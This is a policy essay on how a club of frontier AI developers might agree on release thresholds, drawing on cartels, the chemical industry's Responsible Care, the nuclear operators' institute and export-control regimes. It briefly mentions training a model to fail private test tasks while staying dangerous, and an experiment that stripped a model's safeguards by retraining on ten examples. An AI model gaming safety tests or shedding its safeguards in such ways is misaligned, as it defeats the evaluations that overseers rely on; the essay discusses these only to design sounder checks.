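These averages probably overstate how long a developers' club would last. Researchers often know only when a cartel formally ended, which can be well after it stopped working, and the cartels that authorities catch may differ from those they miss. More importantly, members of a safety club may not profit from restraint as cartel members do. Even if a club lasted four or five years, it would have to reach new decisions about many generations of models. The figures are less applicable to clubs of governments, since Levenstein and Suslow excluded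 state-run cartels because governments also pursue political aims and have other means of enforcement.

### Responsible Care

Industry-run safety programmes are a closer comparison than cartels. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care.

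The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all members to adopt the ten principles and six codes of its Responsible Care program, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing their pollution but set no targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never expelled one for this.

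King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked, using emissions that factories reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production. The programme's members included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

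Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test had little data because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safest to conclude only that the programme did not make its members improve faster, since the evidence that it slowed them is weak.

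The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make their emissions look higher at the start.

King and Lenox think the chemical industry's voluntary programme failed partly because the companies were protecting a shared reputation. A fishing community that overfishes loses its own fish, whereas a chemical company suffers from pollution mainly when the public blames the industry. Its trade association can therefore help by improving public opinion, even if its members pollute as much as before. AI developers are in a similar position, since most victims of a dangerous model would be people outside the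 companies. An agreement among developers might reassure the public and politicians even if they released the same models as before.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three problems for self-regulation programmes. The worst companies may join to hide among better ones, members may do less than they promised, and companies outside may benefit without contributing. An agreement among AI developers would be open to the first two problems if it admitted anyone who signed its principles, and would suffer from the third if it could not restrain outsiders.

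### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators appear to have done better. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. They had seen that one operator's accident could threaten the whole industry, hence the title of the standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*.

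INPO puts pressure on operators through their chief executives. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), one industry executive says the chief executives must explain their decisions to one another and say how they will improve, and another says that when INPO's head calls, "you call him back immediately". The chemical association also used meetings to embarrass lagging companies, so peer pressure alone probably does not explain the difference between the two groups.

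INPO also had a federal regulator behind it. According to King and Lenox, it twice passed its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment. Askell and colleagues likewise suggest that the regulator's ability to monitor the programme and impose real penalties may explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care.

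There are other possible explanations. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers. The operators also had a financial stake in each other's safety. The nuclear blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, points out that a federal law had in effect made them each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Because of these differences, nobody can tell from this comparison how much the regulator contributed.

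Some doubted that the regulator was much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving way to the industry and quoted an NRC official who had complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. A club that seems to be working can give a regulator an excuse to do less, and the club may then lose the backing that made it work. No American reactor has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island, but better equipment, training and regulation could also account for that.

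After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a co-chair of the White House commission on the disaster said it might recommend a body like INPO for oil companies. Claims Journal reported that this body would supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it.

Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, and one company's accident can bring investigations of the others. But they compete much harder, do not insure each other, and have no regulator ready to act on a club's findings. California's penalties for breaking a published safety framework are small compared with what a leading model could earn. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 shows that the federal government can do much more, but the order was unrelated to any breach of an agreement among developers. To give a club the kind of support INPO had, an agency would have to inspect developers that the club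 reported and be able to halt a release if it confirmed the problem.

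## Secrecy, consensus and membership among states and among firms

A regulator can support a club of AI developers only if it knows what the members have promised each other. The governments in the early supplier clubs preferred to keep such promises secret. A club can hide its existence, its guidelines, its decisions in individual cases, or the dangerous information behind those decisions. Companies would find all of these harder to hide than governments do, and they have little to gain by hiding the club's existence or guidelines.

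### What a club can keep secret

Governments keep a club secret mainly to avoid quarrels. If talks fail, no one is embarrassed, and a government that fears being called part of a "cartel" can attend unnoticed. But a secret club cannot recruit openly, and outsiders who discover it will probably assume the worst. For companies, secrecy also carries a legal risk. If rival developers meet in secret and then all delay their models, a court can treat the secrecy as a sign that the delays were coordinated. Openness is no legal defence either, since Stan notes that the subscribers who sued in September built their complaint from public statements. But it does let a judge see what the companies agreed and what they left out.

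Unpublished guidelines also spare governments some arguments, because buyers cannot object to a rule they have never seen. The London Club's members avoided criticism of their weak compromises for two years by keeping their guidelines secret. Among developers, a secret rule about what not to sell would look like evidence of a conspiracy. The public would also be unable to check compliance. If developer A released a model that could break into company networks, nobody outside the agreement could tell whether A had broken the rule or the rule allowed it.

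Developers do have one good reason to keep a threshold secret, which is that publishing it reveals information about the models they hold back. Suppose public guidelines require members to hold back any model that completes a certain simulated attack in three of ten attempts. When a member holds back a model, competitors learn roughly how capable it is, and thieves learn that the member has something worth stealing. If the member's staff designed the test, its details might also reveal trade secrets. The club could publish several thresholds without saying which one a model had crossed. It could also keep the test tasks private, which would stop a developer from training its model to fail those particular tasks while it stayed dangerous in other ways.

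Much of the rest can safely be public. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies and several partners published a common set of risk definitions and tests on 1 December.

Confidentiality is easier to defend for decisions about individual customers. A government that refuses an export licence tells the club's other members but not the press, because the refusal may rest on intelligence and the buyer may be innocent. Developers who told each other about refused customers would have similar reasons for discretion, but a customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott or sue them for defamation. American banks faced a similar problem when sharing suspicions about money launderers, until Congress gave them legal protection in 2001. No comparable law covers AI developers. Confidentiality is harder to defend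 when a developer withholds a whole model, because software makers and governments cannot prepare for a capability they do not know exists.

Almost everyone accepts that some dangerous information should stay secret, such as working attack code that a model has written. Governments and companies differ least on this point. But secrecy means that outsiders have to trust the people who have seen the information. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release may be right or may be advertising, and its customers cannot tell which. Partial secrecy also encourages guessing, as the warnings about encryption did in December.

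### What limits companies' secrecy

A company facing a lawsuit in the United States usually has to give the other side its relevant emails and documents, a process called discovery. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought years of the founders' private emails into public view. A judge can dismiss a weak case before discovery gets far, and can order the parties to keep trade secrets confidential. Even so, a court may one day read whatever developers write to each other. Governments seldom have to disclose their diplomatic records this way, and historians often wait decades to see them.

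Companies that sell shares to the public also owe investors information. A third of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus covered risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for safety incidents and for signs that stronger safeguards might slow product releases. An agreement to withhold models would therefore interest them. US rules require a listed company to announce a major contract within four business days, but only if the contract is enforceable, so an informal promise to rivals would probably not count. However, the company is still not allowed to mislead investors with half-truths. If A told them to expect a new model in spring after promising B to hold it back, shareholders who lost money could sue.

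Frontier AI laws require further disclosures. California's Senate Bill 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from its published safety framework, but the developer must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The developer must also send state officials regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, so it could not easily hide a withheld model from the state. If it published one threshold and secretly applied another, it would risk breaking the law's ban on misleading statements about its framework.

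New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission about them and to report serious incidents. The Commission keeps much of this confidential, so the European rules inform regulators more than the public.

Employees are probably the greatest threat to a secret agreement. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, describes earlier reporting that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models. Amodei confirmed some of that reporting within days.

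A government can imprison an official who leaks a classified decision, whereas a company can usually only dismiss or sue an employee who leaks. Since 2020, federal law has protected American workers who report criminal antitrust violations, and California law protects safety staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers. A company might also reveal an agreement itself, because the first member of a criminal cartel to confess to the Justice Department can escape prosecution.

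### Published rules and confidential cases

Developers could publish their rules, keep individual cases confidential, and let an independent auditor see everything. Suppose developer A's new model reaches the club's threshold. A tells the auditor, who repeats the test and checks that only permitted users can get the model. The other developers do not learn the score. Once a year the auditor publishes how many models it tested, how many reached the threshold, and which developers broke the rules. In a club of five, if one model had reached the threshold and only A had postponed a launch, everyone could guess from these totals whose model it was. The auditor might therefore wait to publish them until the model was on sale or out of date.

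The auditor could also hold the lists of refused customers. If developer B asked about a buyer that developer A had turned away, the auditor could advise B to make further checks without naming A. This would reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it, because the developers would still have agreed to use the lists.

Parts of this arrangement have already been proposed. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker Nvidia had launched the week before, published a draft scheme for reporting incidents and invited comments. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) explains that organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses through a confidential channel. The Alliance would then warn those affected and identify recurring failures. The scheme would keep these reports private under public rules,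 but it does not restrict releases.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei similarly wants legislation that would have developers disclose serious incidents publicly but let them share other sensitive material with evaluators or regulators instead of publishing it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a Chinese scholar, suggests that researchers in China, the United States and elsewhere work out how to run independent checks without exposing model weights or trade secrets.

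The arrangement would depend on the auditor's independence. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a partisan blog, claims that the prospective evaluators come from a movement with close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. The post exaggerates in saying that Anthropic controls all the relevant institutions. But AI safety is a small field, and an evaluator who hopes for a grant or a job from a developer has a reason to be lenient. The members could reduce the problem by paying into a common fund, letting someone else choose the auditor, and requiring evaluators to publish their financial ties.

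### When the most permissive member sets the rule

Suppose five developers want a common rule for models that can exploit software flaws. They agree on which test to use and that a model reaching a threshold score may be offered only to vetted users, but they disagree on the threshold. A wants it at 10% of the test's tasks, B at 20%, C at 30%, D at 50% and E at 80%. Each would accept a higher threshold than the one it proposed but would prefer no rule to one with a lower threshold.

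Under the consensus rule, E vetoes every threshold below 80%, and nobody vetoes 80%, so 80% becomes the common threshold. A model that completes 60% of the tasks can go on general sale even though four of the five developers wanted to restrict it. E has given up nothing, and the others gain only the assurance that no member will sell a model that scores 80% or more.

E might be willing to accept 60%, but it has no reason to admit this unless the others offer something in return, such as help with safeguards. The veto also protects whatever rule the club already has. If models improve and the others want a stricter threshold next year, E can refuse again.

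| Arrangement | Threshold | Who may sell a model that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus among all five | 80% | All five |
| Smaller club without E | 50% | E |
| Smaller club without D and E | 30% | D and E |
| 80% for everyone, 30% for A, B and C | 80% or 30% | D and E |
| Majority vote, if everyone obeys | 30% | Nobody |

Whether a smaller club works depends on what E can build. Leaving E out does no harm for now if its best model completes 20% of the tasks, but if that model completes 60%, the other four would be turning away customers whom E could serve the same day.

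Majority voting looks best in the table, but it would probably end in a quarrel and leave only the club of three. C's proposal would win, because A and B would help C defeat anything laxer, and D and E would help it defeat anything stricter. D and E would then probably leave, because they would rather have no rule than this one. Requiring four votes out of five would produce a threshold of 50% and drive away only E. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can let a two-thirds majority tighten the phase-out schedules because outvoted governments remain bound and the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. A developers' club can't keep outvoted members bound or restrict trade with those that leave, and an outvoted company might sue its competitors.

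Stricter rules for some members are probably the best of the three remedies. A, B and C would restrict themselves as much as they would in a club of their own, and D and E would at least promise to respect 80%. The nuclear suppliers allowed something similar in 1978, when Czechoslovakia and Poland promised more than the common guidelines required. However, E could advertise its membership to customers who do not know that it follows the weaker rule, so the club would have to publish which rule each member had accepted.

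Reaching consensus is also slow. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, notes that a UN group of government experts first met in 2004 to discuss conduct in cyberspace. The process took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, and the next group deadlocked. Five companies could move faster, but they would need to revise their threshold with nearly every generation of models.

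### Chinese developers

Chinese developers are the outsiders most likely to supply what a group of American developers withheld. The Indian Express notes that China's open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers do not apply to them.

Chinese state media attacked Amodei's September proposal that developers in democratic countries coordinate first. China Daily compared it to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper thought one aim of the proposal was to blunt China's progress. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) argued that excluding China from AI governance would raise costs and risks for everyone. China's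 foreign ministry condemned "alarmism" and confrontation, according to Știrile ProTV's *China refuză să încetinească dezvoltarea IA și atacă liderii tech americani*.

The charge has some merit. In the same essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to restrict sales of essential technology to China. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that the rules were meant to keep it behind. The nuclear suppliers also wrote their rules before most countries could join, but they invited the Soviet Union from the start, and the countries they left out were mainly buyers, whereas China's developers are suppliers. But Amodei included coordination with authoritarian governments as a later step, and state newspapers have their own reasons to portray any American proposal as containment.

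Știrile ProTV reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for faster development of safeguards against AI security risks and for broad international cooperation. But a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that the United States must first prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. China also has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Brazil and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea did not sign.

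Some people at Chinese developers object to restricting release on principle. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. But he writes that he has no choice but to join a "cruel arms race", because other companies would go on developing their models if he stopped. An agreement among developers is supposed to relieve this pressure. Liu does not speak for DeepSeek, but his post suggests that a Chinese developer might consider an offer of mutual restraint that did not leave American companies permanently ahead.

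A Chinese company would still need its government's tolerance to join, and American members could break export-control law by sharing technical details with it. Promising jointly to follow a published threshold would be easier than sharing test results. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments on similar terms in 2024.

### Open-weight developers and the Open Secure AI Alliance

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance want to strengthen defenders by sharing tools instead of withholding models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, alter and run on their own computers. Its main example is the July attack on Hugging Face, when closed AI tools blocked part of the company's analysis because they could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model,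 to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

This is good evidence against a permanent ban on capable open-weight models. It is weaker evidence against a short delay, because Hugging Face managed with a model months behind the best closed ones. Vetted access might also have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it before the attack. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since organisations that run their own models need chips.

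The Alliance includes Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Cohere and SpaceXAI. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still outside it in October, and that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now runs it and vets applicants. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, explained that there were some organisations "you may not want to be part of this". He also conceded that members would sometimes ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

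The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed July's open letter supporting open weights, and that Anthropic did not. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. In its statement, NVIDIA opposes "blanket restrictions" but accepts that open models can be misused. Both positions would be compatible with a threshold that left most open-weight models unrestricted, and the remaining dispute is about the few models that reach it.

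Open-weight developers would want the test to treat them fairly. Retraining can also weaken the safeguards of closed models, and some developers let customers retrain theirs. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers weakened an OpenAI model's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. If customers can retrain a model, the club should therefore test it with its safeguards removed, whether or not its weights are public. Open-weight developers would still lose more when a model failed, because they cannot restrict published weights to vetted users or control the copies.

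### The case for starting small

The critics' complaints are reasons to enlarge the club, but a larger club would probably contain more members like E. Seven governments founded the London Club, and five companies founded the gene synthesis consortium. Only a few developers can build the most dangerous models at any one time, so they can agree on a rule while they are still the only suppliers and find out whether the test works before asking others to accept it.

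The founders might write rules that suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this objection to Amodei's proposed legislation. Ya Libnan quotes him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. A club could partly meet this objection by exempting models far below the threshold and paying for smaller members' tests. It could also admit any developer that passed an audit, so that no single member could keep a rival out, as China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

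Some developers will refuse to join however fair the rules are. Members could agree that a restriction ends once an outsider puts an equivalent model on general sale, so that they don't lose customers for nothing. Each member would be tempted to claim that an outsider's weaker model was equivalent, so the auditor would have to decide. Amodei's proposed legislation would bind American companies that refuse to join, but it could not compel Z.ai to withhold a model in China.

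### Adherence without membership

A supplier can also follow a club's guidelines without joining. Seven governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Under its published guidelines, members should refuse almost all sales of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The members invite every other government to apply the same guidelines unilaterally. Israel promised to do so in 1991, and India did so in 2008, eight years before it became a member.

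Adherence can benefit a country's companies. The United States punishes foreign companies that sell missile technology, but its law generally exempts a company whose government adheres to the guidelines and has licensed the sale.

China's record shows the weakness of the arrangement. China promised in 1992 to observe the guidelines, and the next year the United States imposed sanctions after concluding that China had sold missile technology to Pakistan. China denied breaking its promise. An adherent interprets the guidelines itself and does not attend the meetings where members compare interpretations. China applied for membership in 2004, but the members have not admitted it.

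A developer could adhere in the same way. DeepSeek or Mistral could announce that it would apply the club's threshold to its own models, without sharing test results or meeting with American competitors. This would let a Chinese developer avoid appearing to accept American leadership and let an open-weight developer keep opposing a general ban. The antitrust risk would be lower than for membership, but a court might still treat several such announcements as acceptance of an invitation. The club would have to publish its threshold and enough of its test for outsiders to apply the threshold themselves.

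An adherent's promise would be more credible if someone checked it. The adherent could ask the club's auditor to test its models, or choose an evaluator in its own country who used the same test and published whether the model had passed. In return, members could warn it about jailbreaks that affect its models, which would take them little effort. Members would probably want an open-weight adherent's test results before it released a model, since a failed test afterwards would come too late to prevent the release.
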